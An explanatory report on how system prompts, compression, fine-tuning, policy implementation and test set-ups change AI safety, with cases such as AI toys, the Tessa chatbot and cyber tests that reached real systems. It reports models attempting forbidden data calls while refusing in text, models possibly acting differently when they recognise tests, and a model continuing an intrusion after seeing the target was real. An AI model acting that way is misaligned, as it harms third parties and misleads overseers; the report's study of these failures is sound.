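The furniture shop could easily write its own tool-encouraging prompt. Suppose customers complain that the chatbot asks for their order number when it could look up the order by name, so a developer adds "always check the order database first". Neither the developer nor the shop's manager would think of this as changing a safeguard, but the instruction resembles the prompt under which five of the six models did worst.

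### What a test in conversation misses

All six models sometimes attempted a forbidden call but refused in their final answer. Even with the safety prompt, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. GPT-5.2 was the most extreme case. With the tool-encouraging prompt, it gave a refusal that revealed no private data in 266 runs, about 35% of the total. Someone who graded only the final answers would count all 266 as safe, but in 211 of them the model had also attempted a forbidden call. In the other 55, or 7% of all runs, it refused and attempted nothing forbidden.

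Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. A model might have looked up the records, seen that they were private and declined to share them, and the program would have scored this the same as a false refusal. But for a hospital, opening a patient's file without permission may already be a violation.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mostly rewards refusals in text, so it only partly carries over to decisions about using tools. They did not look inside the models, so this remains a hypothesis. Whatever the cause, a conversation-only test can't detect the problem because it gives the model no tools. If a provider has tested a model only this way, an operator can learn little from its refusal rate about what the model will do with access to a customer database.

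Blocking forbidden calls with software outside the model worked better than relying on the model to refuse. The models still attempted these calls about as often as before (the test could have missed a change smaller than roughly 10 percentage points). But with the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which private data reached the user fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. For the furniture shop, this means limiting what the order database will return to the chatbot, regardless of the system prompt.

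Some additions to a model change its behaviour very little. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on their own and inside three *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's work into several steps or calls. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Averaged over all models and tests, two of the scaffolds changed the results by less than one point. The third, which splits a task among several calls and merges the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

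Much of that drop may reflect how Gringras measured safety. The splitting step often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the model was answering a different question. Changing the format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. Some models also differed so much that the average is almost no help to an operator choosing between them. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

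### A different language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that whether refusals weaken in languages with little training data, such as Swahili or Javanese, depends on the model. Researchers have generally expected refusals to weaken in these languages. The study sent 315 prompts in ten languages to 16 models from five companies. Each model was tested at up to four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and answered every prompt ten times at each setting.

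Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones, while the GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Several of the 22 are the same model at different settings, so they are not independent results. At the standard setting, 6 of the 16 models did worst in English.

The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22% of the prompts in English and 12% in Bengali. Failure to understand the requests probably doesn't explain the lower Bengali rate, because an audit found it in only 2.2% of the Grok answers it checked.

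On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but the group included eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok. The language in which a model does worst therefore depends on the requests as well as the model. Some of the prompts were also flawed. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and an automated check rated 45 of the 315 original prompts harmless or mostly harmless. These flaws make the exact rates uncertain, though bad translations explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder individual prompts were in one language than in another.

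A shop that opens a Polish website therefore can't work out its chatbot's refusal rate in Polish from the rate in English, or even tell whether it will be higher or lower. Polish was not among the ten languages.

### Sampling settings

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Operators raise it to make answers more varied.

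Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study of open models in which changing sampling settings raised the rate of unsafe behaviour from 0% to over 95% in some cases. They found a much smaller effect in newer models. Between temperatures of 0.4 and 1.3, a model's overall rate of unsafe answers varied by 0.26 to 2.51 percentage points. The two studies used different models and methods, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better safety training.

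An average can stay stable while individual answers change a lot. Zhang and colleagues also cite *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), which tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Larsen ran each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts on different runs, from refusal to partial or full compliance. Yet the average rate of compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, perhaps because some of those answers made too little sense to count as help.

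This instability matters most when users can try again. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A test that sent the request once would most likely record a refusal. The risk also varies by subject. In Larsen's more detailed test of one model, 89% of the copyright prompts got unstable answers, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did.

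Temperature may also matter more after further training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that a higher temperature always made Llama-based models more harmful on average, but had no clear effect on Mistral-based models.

### Deliberate changes and routine engineering

Some operators set out to change what a model will say, as xAI did when it changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can go further and edit out its refusals. People can also hide harmful training data in examples that each look innocent, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes. Providers can ban these practices and look for violations.

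Routine engineering is harder to guard against because nobody involved thinks of it as a safety decision. One example is *fine-tuning*, further training on the operator's own examples, which the furniture shop might use to teach a model its products and tone. Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same problem in later models. Training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems made both substantially less safe, though training them on harmful examples reduced safety more.

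The loss of safety seems to come mostly from the new content or format of the training data, rather than from the training process itself. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, models trained on answers they had written themselves became safer at first and ended up only slightly less safe than before. Training on the original answers did much more damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the internal route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. If so, the model may still recognise that the request is harmful, which would help to explain why its refusals can be recovered. The models in the mathematics test are small, so a large commercial model might lose more safety than they did, or less.

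An operator that wants to save money may switch to a compressed copy of its model. *Quantization* compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision, for example as one of 16 values in a 4-bit copy. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared compressed copies of six small models with the originals or the most precise version available. In nine copies, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The table shows four of these copies. AWQ and GPTQ are compression methods, and the quality score measures how closely an answer matches a reference text.

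| Compressed copy | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A developer who checked only the quality of the answers would probably approve all four.

Compression can make a model refuse more often or less often. Kaya found that Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts after ordinary 4-bit compression, down from 45.0% for the original. The compressed model was no better at recognising harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Qwen2.5-3B instead complied more often after compression when Kaya's software wrote the start of the model's answer.

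To find the cause, Kaya added errors the same size as the rounding error to the weights. Random errors had almost no effect on average, but reversing the rounding error reversed the change in behaviour. So the effect depends on exactly how the weights were rounded, which a label such as "4-bit" does not specify. One popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not significantly change either model's behaviour in Kaya's tests, and Kadadekar also found only small changes in refusals with it. The two studies agree less on AWQ. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused far less than the original, while Kaya's did not show the shift that ordinary 4-bit compression had caused. The studies used different prompts and software, so a developer can't rely on either result to predict how another copy will behave.

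Besides quantizing a model, operators can shrink it by *pruning*, which sets some of its weights to zero. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that pruning can quickly damage refusals in small models, although Gemma-2-2B lost at most 2% of its safety with a fifth of its weights pruned.

A new *template*, the standard text that software wraps around each message, is another change that few people would review for safety. Kaya had to hold the date in Llama's template constant to keep the runs comparable, which shows that the text a model reads can change without anyone editing it. The experiment did not measure whether a different date would affect refusals.

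A quick check before and after such a change can mislead in either direction. Kaya's 8-bit copies behaved almost exactly like the originals on average, but the verdict still changed on 3 to 10% of prompts. If a developer tries five prompts and one answer gets worse, this may be chance. If none gets worse, the developer could easily have missed a real drop of 10 points.

### Could the model be recognising the test?

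A model may also behave worse in a product than in the provider's test because it detects the test and behaves more carefully during it. If so, it could behave worse with live users even if the operator copied every setting from the test.

Some evidence supports the idea that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research in which leading models distinguished test transcripts from real ones much better than chance. It also describes experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests. This shows that test awareness can affect safety, but not how often it does so in an ordinary test.

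Models that mention being tested also tend to refuse more, but this may be because obviously harmful requests both look like tests and prompt refusals. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) addressed this by taking reasoning in which a model had said it was being tested, and letting the model continue with that sentence either kept or cut. For sentences about safety tests, the published rates work out at about 74.6% refusals with the sentence and 73.5% without it. This comparison could understate the effect of awareness, because in about 69% of the cut versions the model returned to the idea of a test anyway.

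*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested how 35 models responded to harmful requests described in different ways. Calling a request hypothetical raised compliance by up to 30 points. Calling it "graded" or "real" lowered compliance by 5 to 6 points where the effect was significant, perhaps because both labels suggest that the answer matters. If models were careful only in tests, the "real" label should have raised compliance. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons were significant.

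Test recognition probably does not explain most of the differences in results between system prompts in the GAP benchmark. The scenarios and mock tools were the same under all three prompts, so a model that recognised them would have had nearly the same clues each time. But the safety prompt itself might have made the exercise look more like a test, and Cartagena and Teixeira did not check for this. Recognition could also have made all the scores too high, in which case the models would attempt forbidden calls more often in real use than in the benchmark.

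That explanation is even less likely for the effects of compression, because Kaya's original and compressed models received identical prompts, and scaling the rounding error up or down changed their behaviour roughly in proportion.

An ordinary before-and-after comparison of a deployed product can't separate the two explanations. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in the provider's test and 75% in the furniture shop's live chat. Both the settings and the appearance of the requests have changed, so someone has to vary them separately to find out which matters, as in this invented example.

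| Settings | Requests look like | Refusals if only settings matter | Refusals if only test recognition matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's | A test | 95% | 95% |
| Provider's | Ordinary messages | 95% | 75% |
| Shop's | A test | 75% | 95% |
| Shop's | Ordinary messages | 75% | 75% |

People usually have results only for the first and last rows, where the two explanations predict the same figures. The predictions differ in the middle rows. Real results could fall between the two predictions, since the shop's system prompt might also make a test harder to recognise. The requests must ask for the same thing in both styles, and the researchers should check whether the model notices the difference, preferably by examining its internal signals, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

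In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with one model, gpt-oss-20b. They varied whether the wording resembled a test or real use and, separately, whether the model reasoned at medium or high depth. Test-like wording mainly made the model reason at greater length and obey instructions to give only the answer less often, with little consistent gain in accuracy. But the tasks were mostly mathematics, code repair and citations, so the results are little evidence of whether the model would refuse a harmful request. Repeating the design with the three GAP system prompts and real tool calls would test this more directly.

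## Why are usage policies applied differently from how they are written?

A usage policy has no effect until people turn it into instructions, settings and duties for staff. Each time they do, they can lose part of the policy's meaning or the means of enforcing it. In 2025 a consumer group found that a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model would discuss sex in explicit detail, although OpenAI's rules required the bear's maker to keep such content from children.

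### From a written rule to a talking toy

A policy passes through six steps. The provider writes a rule. The operator accepts it, turns it into rules for its own product, and passes those on to its staff and software. Someone then has to detect breaches, and someone has to act on them.

OpenAI's rules on children in November 2025 were partly definite and partly vague. NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI prohibited "any use of our services to exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18" and applied this to every developer. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, also quotes requirements that operators "keep minors safe" and not expose them to "age-inappropriate content", such as graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content. A toy maker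 could tell from these rules that its bear must not talk about sex, but not whether the bear may tell a five-year-old that the matches are in the kitchen drawer, or whether the answer should change when the child is twelve.

OpenAI also told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet it let toy makers build them into products for younger children. A toy maker could conclude either that its product was forbidden or that the age limit did not apply to toys, and it had a commercial reason to prefer the second conclusion.

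Google has a clearer rule, which forbids developers from using its AI in products intended for minors, according to *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Futurism's article on a later PIRG report. PIRG still found at least five AI toys online that were described as using Google's Gemini models. Some of those descriptions may be false, but if any is accurate, a clear rule did not keep Gemini out of children's toys.

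Acceptance usually takes a few clicks. When PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five providers, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. On three of the platforms, the testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes. An operator could lie in answer to Anthropic's questions, but an honest one would have to think about them, and the provider would learn which customers to watch.

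Next, the operator must turn the policy into rules its product can follow. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, suggests rewriting each requirement as seven items: who acts, what they do, what it affects, under what condition, what decision the control produces, what record it leaves and who is accountable. Koch's example is an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. Software can easily enforce a rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval, but it cannot check in advance whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, so Koch leaves fairness to careful design, audits and human review.

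Koch uses "policy fidelity" to mean how well a control preserves the meaning of the original rule. If a toy maker reduced "keep minors safe" to a list of banned words, the software could apply the list perfectly and still tell a child where to find pills. Koch has not tested the method on real products, but filling in the seven items would show a toy maker what it had left undecided. For "age-inappropriate content", it would have to specify the child's age, and the bear that PIRG tested had no age setting.

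The operator then passes its rules on to staff and software, often through the system prompt. The wording of this prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it also gives companies tools to detect harmful content, but the researchers could not establish whether toy makers were required to use these tools or whether they actually used them.

### What three toys said to testers

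Murray and colleagues bought four AI toys but fully tested only three because the fourth could not hold an internet connection. One of the toys, a bear named Kumma, comes from the Singapore-based company FoloToy.

| Toy | Age set by testers | Household dangers it helped to find | Mature topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio | 5 | Plastic bags | Refused to discuss weapons, even in a story about Norse warriors |
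| Miko 3, a small robot | 5 | Plastic bags, matches | Forgot earlier messages too quickly for a long conversation |
| Kumma | No setting | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Discussed a wide range of sexual topics explicitly |

The Curio toy is unrelated to xAI's Grok model. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so OpenAI's policy probably covered both the rocket and the bear. Their different behaviour suggests that much depended on how each toy maker applied the policy. The comparison is rough, because Curio also lists Perplexity, another AI company, and does not disclose which model produces the toy's answers.

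The testers were adults who pressed Kumma for up to an hour, and they thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. But Kumma also raised new sexual topics on its own, including role play between teachers and students. FoloToy's own precautions were clearly too weak, but it had also built on a model with a known weakness in long conversations, where OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable.

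Kumma's owners could switch models on a web page, which makes it harder to say whose policy applied. Kumma had the sexual conversations while running the default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match while running Mistral Large, a model from another company, so OpenAI's rules are a poor explanation for those instructions. Futurism describes both incidents without mentioning the switch.

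Other AI toy makers besides FoloToy also took weak precautions. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media and technology for families, tested AI toys and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children, although every product had guardrails on sensitive topics.

### Who noticed, and what happened next

OpenAI says that it monitors its services for violations, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published the conversations. The monitoring had not stopped a toy whose problems a few testers could find by talking to it. OpenAI may have caught other breaches early, and those would not have made the news.

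After the suspension, FoloToy briefly stopped selling Kumma. When the bear went back on sale, PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to the news article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. So publicity and the suspension probably made this toy safer. It is less clear whether the suspension lasted. In 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. FoloToy may have made a false claim, or it may have opened a new account under another name, which would not have been difficult given how little OpenAI asked at sign-up.

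Other toys kept failing in PIRG's 2026 tests, which covered seven. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny produced sexually explicit content for the second year running, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and those of the GoLabs AI Panda after 30 to 40. Switching the panda off and on did not restore its safeguards because it remembered earlier conversations, so a young child could pick up the toy after an older sibling had worn them down. A five-minute test before launch would have missed both the gradual weakening and the failure to reset.

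Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the toys that PIRG flagged. The retailers were outside the chain from the AI provider's policy to the toy, but they could stop sales. California has gone further and banned toys with built-in chatbots, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Political scientists have long studied how a policy that nobody opposes can still fail through many small steps. The classic account is *Implementation* (1973) by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. In 1966 a US federal agency promised about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, to create jobs for unemployed residents. Years later, the programme had created very few. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points and 70 agreements that the programme needed. If each agreement independently has a 99%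 chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. At 95% each, it is about 3%.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that this model is too pessimistic, because most programmes are carried out in some form. People who fail to get an agreement can try again, and an official who has approved one part of a project is more likely to approve the next. If each of the 70 agreements had a 95% chance of success and they were perfectly correlated, so that all succeeded or all failed, the chance of getting all 70 would be 95%.

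Retrying makes a large difference, but only if someone notices the failure. The table assumes one retry per failed step, with the same chance of success as the first attempt.

| Chance that each step succeeds | No second attempt | Second attempt after every failure | Second attempt after one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% | 53% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 4% |

In Oakland, a missing agreement was hard to overlook because it held up the work, but an AI product can launch without any of its safeguards. If FoloToy's developers never write a rule about knives, the bear still talks, customers still buy it, and nobody has a reason to try again until a tester asks the bear where to find knives. The right-hand column therefore fits AI operators better than Bowen's more hopeful assumption, at least until someone outside the company reports a problem. FoloToy tried again after PIRG's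 report, with better results.

Bowen's point about correlation applies well to AI operators. At a small company, the same few people often read the policy, write the system prompt and decide whether to test it, so if they are careless at one step, they are probably careless at the others. Suppose each of 1,000 operators must get six steps right, and the average success rate at each step is 95%. If failures are independent, about 735 operators get everything right. If instead 900 careful operators succeed 99% of the time at each step and 100 careless ones succeed 59% of the time, the average is still 95%, but about 852 operators get everything right. Of the 148 that do not, 96 are careless operators.

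Going by the invented figures, a provider could find most of the trouble by looking closely at a small group of operators, if it can identify them. Sign-up questions would help. Correlated mistakes are also a problem for AI, because every operator has to interpret the same wording from the provider. When that wording is vague, many operators may misread it in the same way, and their errors will not average out.

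### Discretion and clear rules

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) explains why even people who accept a policy can apply it differently from how it is written. Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have too many cases and too little time, and their rules rarely settle what to do in each one. They cope by developing routines, such as sorting people into a few familiar types or giving most of their attention to the cases they can resolve. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy the public experiences.

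Suppose a policy forbids sexual content for minors, but users rarely state their age. A reviewer who has two minutes for each conversation flagged by a monitor might start closing every case in which the user has not given an age. The reviewer would then be enforcing the policy only when users say they are children, even though the written rule had not changed. The reviewer's manager might never find out, because the closed cases would look like harmless ones.

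Some of this discretion now lies with software. If a toy maker's system prompt tells a model to "keep the conversation suitable for children", the model determines what that means in each conversation. The model does not face the time pressure that Lipsky's teachers did, but its interpretation can still drift, as it did in the toys that gave child-appropriate answers early in a conversation and explicit ones later. Nobody at the toy maker chose that interpretation or knew it had changed.

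More specific rules leave less to interpretation, which may be why doctors in a study cited by Carroll and colleagues were almost twice as likely to follow clear recommendations as vague ones. Researchers rated how specific each recommendation was, and the doctors reported whether they had followed it. The real gap could be larger, since doctors may have reported following vague advice that they had barely acted on. But if the clear recommendations covered easier tasks, clarity mattered less than the figure suggests.

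A clear version of "keep minors safe" for a toy maker might forbid the toy from telling anyone where to find knives, medicines, matches or guns in a home, however long the conversation has lasted. A developer could test this in an afternoon. But the list omits bleach, and Murray and colleagues mention a New York Times article in which a reporter's friend got another Curio toy to say where to find some. A provider could keep the general duty to protect minors and add the list as a minimum, so that a toy maker could not defend the bleach answer by saying that bleach wasn't listed. Reviewers would still need discretion for unlisted dangers.

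### Forty-five federal requirements

Outsiders cannot always tell whether a binding rule has been carried out. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho reviewed public records and could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 US federal requirements on AI (cited in Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, *Between Niti and Nyaya*, 2026). The requirements came from two executive orders and the AI in Government Act.

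Fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements were verified, which means at most 17 were verified and at least 28 were not. Agencies may have completed some of the unverified requirements without publishing anything, completed others late or in part, and never started the rest. If agencies publicly document only half the tasks they complete, 17 verified requirements would suggest about 34 completed ones, but we cannot tell from the public record alone whether half is the right share.

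The lack of a public record is weak evidence that an agency failed to train its staff as required, because it had no duty to announce the training. But if an agency must publish a list of its AI systems and no list can be found, it has very probably failed to comply. Lawrence, Cui and Ho also found that nearly half of the agencies had not published an inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. This is stronger evidence of non-compliance than the 40% figure that news reports and later papers tend to quote.

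Verification also does not show that a requirement had its intended effect. An agency could publish an inventory that omits its riskiest system. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a related problem in North Carolina, where a state framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but gives them no enforceable right to notice. An agency could record the duty as adopted, and a resident who never received a notice could not enforce it.

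AI providers know even less about their operators than Lawrence, Cui and Ho could learn about federal agencies. A provider has a record that the toy maker accepted the policy, and may have the traffic from its toys. Unless the provider asks, it has no record of whether the toy maker wrote any rules for its product, told its staff about them or tested a conversation longer than five minutes.

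## What do documented failures show about configuration as a cause?

A changed or mistaken setting contributed to several of the best-known AI failures, usually alongside other problems. Outsiders mostly learn about the settings from a company involved in the failure, which may have a reason to prefer one explanation. Readers can check that explanation by asking which version was tested, which was running when the harm occurred, who made the change, and whether the safety measure as designed would have prevented the harm. A recent change is not always the cause, because the tested settings might have allowed the same harm.

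### Tessa and the added answers

Psychologists at several American universities designed Tessa, a chatbot to help prevent eating disorders in women at risk. It ran on software from X2AI, later renamed Cass. Tessa led each user through eight conversations on subjects such as body image, exercise and healthy eating, using answers the researchers had written in advance. These fixed answers were its main safeguard. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, said that by design Tessa "couldn't go off the rails", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

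The researchers tested Tessa in a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of eating disorders. After three and six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen further among the women offered the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. These concerns are a major risk factor for eating disorders (Yahoo Life, *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice*, 2023). The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the trial found no difference in how far the women accepted thinness as an ideal (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2022). Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) write in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* that Tessa showed potential to reduce the onset of eating disorders.

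The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a non-profit that had funded the original work, then offered Tessa to the public. The dates below come from Michigan Public and Futurism.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | NEDA makes Tessa available on its website |
| Later in 2022 | Cass adds generative AI to all its products, so that Tessa can compose new answers |
| October 2022 | NEDA passes on a complaint that Tessa tells users to replace "unhealthy" snacks with "healthy" ones |
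| Early 2023 | According to Cass, NEDA reports a generated answer that breaks its guidelines, and Cass corrects it |
| 24 May 2023 | News breaks that NEDA is closing its telephone helpline while promoting Tessa |
| 30 May 2023 | NEDA takes Tessa down, less than 24 hours after receiving screenshots from a user |

The screenshots came from Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood. She asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit, advice that can make an eating disorder worse.

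NEDA and Cass give different accounts of the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Michiel Rauws, the founder and chief executive of Cass, said the generative feature was part of a systems upgrade that NEDA's contract covered. Both statements could be true, because a contract can cover upgrades in general without the vendor telling the client about each one.

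Thompson's other remarks suggest that she did not know. After the shutdown she told Yahoo Life that Tessa was "a closed system", which would ask users to rephrase a message it did not understand. She was describing the version Cass had replaced months earlier. Rauws's account of the complaint in early 2023 suggests that she might have known, since it means that someone at NEDA had seen a generated answer. But that person could have reported a bad answer without realising that the software had composed it. Thompson said she did not know which incident Rauws meant.

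The tested version very probably would not have given Maxwell this advice, because it could only give prewritten answers and Thompson said the researchers would never have written such advice. The upgrade is therefore the most likely cause of the dieting advice, but restoring the old version would not have made Tessa safe.

### What the original Tessa got wrong

The researchers had themselves published many of the original version's mistakes. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a conversation in which Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal. One user replied "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to take a moment to pat themselves on the back. The team changed the response to thank users for thinking about the question, which removed the praise but still ignored the user's plan not to eat. When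 a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa told them to keep recognising their great qualities. A chatbot can make such mistakes and still do well in a trial, because the trial measures only the average change in a group.

The researchers found the mistakes by reading transcripts. From December 2019 to May 2020, seven team members divided up each month's conversations and together spent at most 60 hours reviewing 52,129 messages from 2,409 users. They found only a few minor errors in the half of the messages that arrived from 10 March 2020 onwards, after many corrections. Because the reviewers had no shared scoring rules, this result is weak evidence of how safe the corrected version was. The review is good evidence that a small team could find obvious problems in about ten hours a month.

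Chan and colleagues recommended continuing the review even after a chatbot is "finalized", because any change can introduce new faults. For example, a reminder they added in January 2020 broke the unsubscribe function, and one user who tried to leave got trapped in a long exchange. Regular review after Cass's upgrade might well have revealed the dieting advice before Maxwell did.

Besides prewritten answers, the tested version used an AI algorithm to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative, and Chan and colleagues called it a hybrid. Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based, and that nobody can assume a chatbot's results will hold after a software upgrade. Their warning about upgrades is sound, but an algorithm that picks the wrong prewritten answer is still very different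 from one that can write a diet plan.

If Rauws is right that the snack advice was prewritten, the generative upgrade does not explain the complaint about it. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team wrote the advice or that it was part of the original program. It may have come from elsewhere on the company's platform, which supplied Tessa with ready-made modules for situations such as a crisis or swearing. In that case, the public version differed from the researchers' script in a second way.

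NEDA had also changed who used Tessa. The researchers designed it for women aged 18 to 30 and turned away people who already appeared to have an eating disorder, but anyone could visit NEDA's website. Traffic to Tessa rose by 600% after NEDA announced the end of its helpline. Alexis Conason, a clinical psychologist, told Yahoo Life that a tool built for prevention could not understand how to help someone who was already ill. Thompson later said NEDA had not meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection as the helpline. Even if Tessa had not been altered, many of its users would have been unlike those in the trial, and that was NEDA's decision rather than Cass's.

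### An open connection in Irregular's security tests

In 2026, a mistake in a test set-up at Irregular, an Israeli security company, affected four of the largest AI developers. Irregular tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks, so that developers can plan safeguards before release. In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the connection was open, and some of them broke into real organisations' systems.

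The safeguard here was isolation, or cutting the test machines off from everything outside. In November 2026, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference that "the isolation guards were not set up as they were intended", Bloomberg reported. He blamed human error and time pressure, and said the models had not subverted the safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says developers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours.

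The developers' accounts support him on the main point. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says its models went through an open path, and OpenAI (2026) says its model's case involved no sophisticated escape. Working isolation would almost certainly have prevented these break-ins. This is the clearest case in this section of a configuration error causing a failure.

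The meaning of "as intended" is less clear. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, which suggests the two companies had different ideas of how the tests should run. Irregular says controlled internet access is sometimes essential for a realistic test, and it now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. If the companies had no agreed written configuration, Irregular's engineers had nothing to check the settings against.

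Anthropic had deliberately switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring to measure what the models could do, and it says those safeguards would have blocked the break-ins. It also says that checking all routes to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incidents date from April, but neither company noticed until late July, when Anthropic searched its records because of a separate incident at OpenAI.

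The models also responded differently to the same mistake. Anthropic found six runs in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems.

| Model | Runs | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
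| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The same open connection would have led to less damage if every model had stopped once it had good evidence that the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison, because the models faced different scenarios and there were only six runs. Still, the four Opus runs show that the connection alone does not fully explain what happened.

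Irregular's explanation of how one real company became a target is harder to assess. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that matched a real web address. Irregular attributes this to a human oversight, says the address was not widely known, and recommends repeated checks because new addresses appear all the time. Woodward, an outside academic quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record, pointed out that these are three different causes: a failed process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. He said only one can explain this case, and Irregular does not say which. The causes would also call for different remedies, since a better search before the test would not have found an address registered later.

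The shared name cannot explain Anthropic's other two incidents, in which the models reached organisations with no such connection to the test. Careful naming would therefore have removed one target without fixing the main fault.

### Should testers rely on isolation?

OpenAI's guide *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, two weeks after Lahav's remarks, advises against relying on isolation alone. OpenAI combines isolation with training the model to behave well, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. It drew this conclusion from a different incident, in which its models broke out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

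The two companies are describing different failures, which is why they seem to disagree about whether isolation works. A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed a third kind.

| Test | Internet access | How the models got beyond the test | Would correct settings have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
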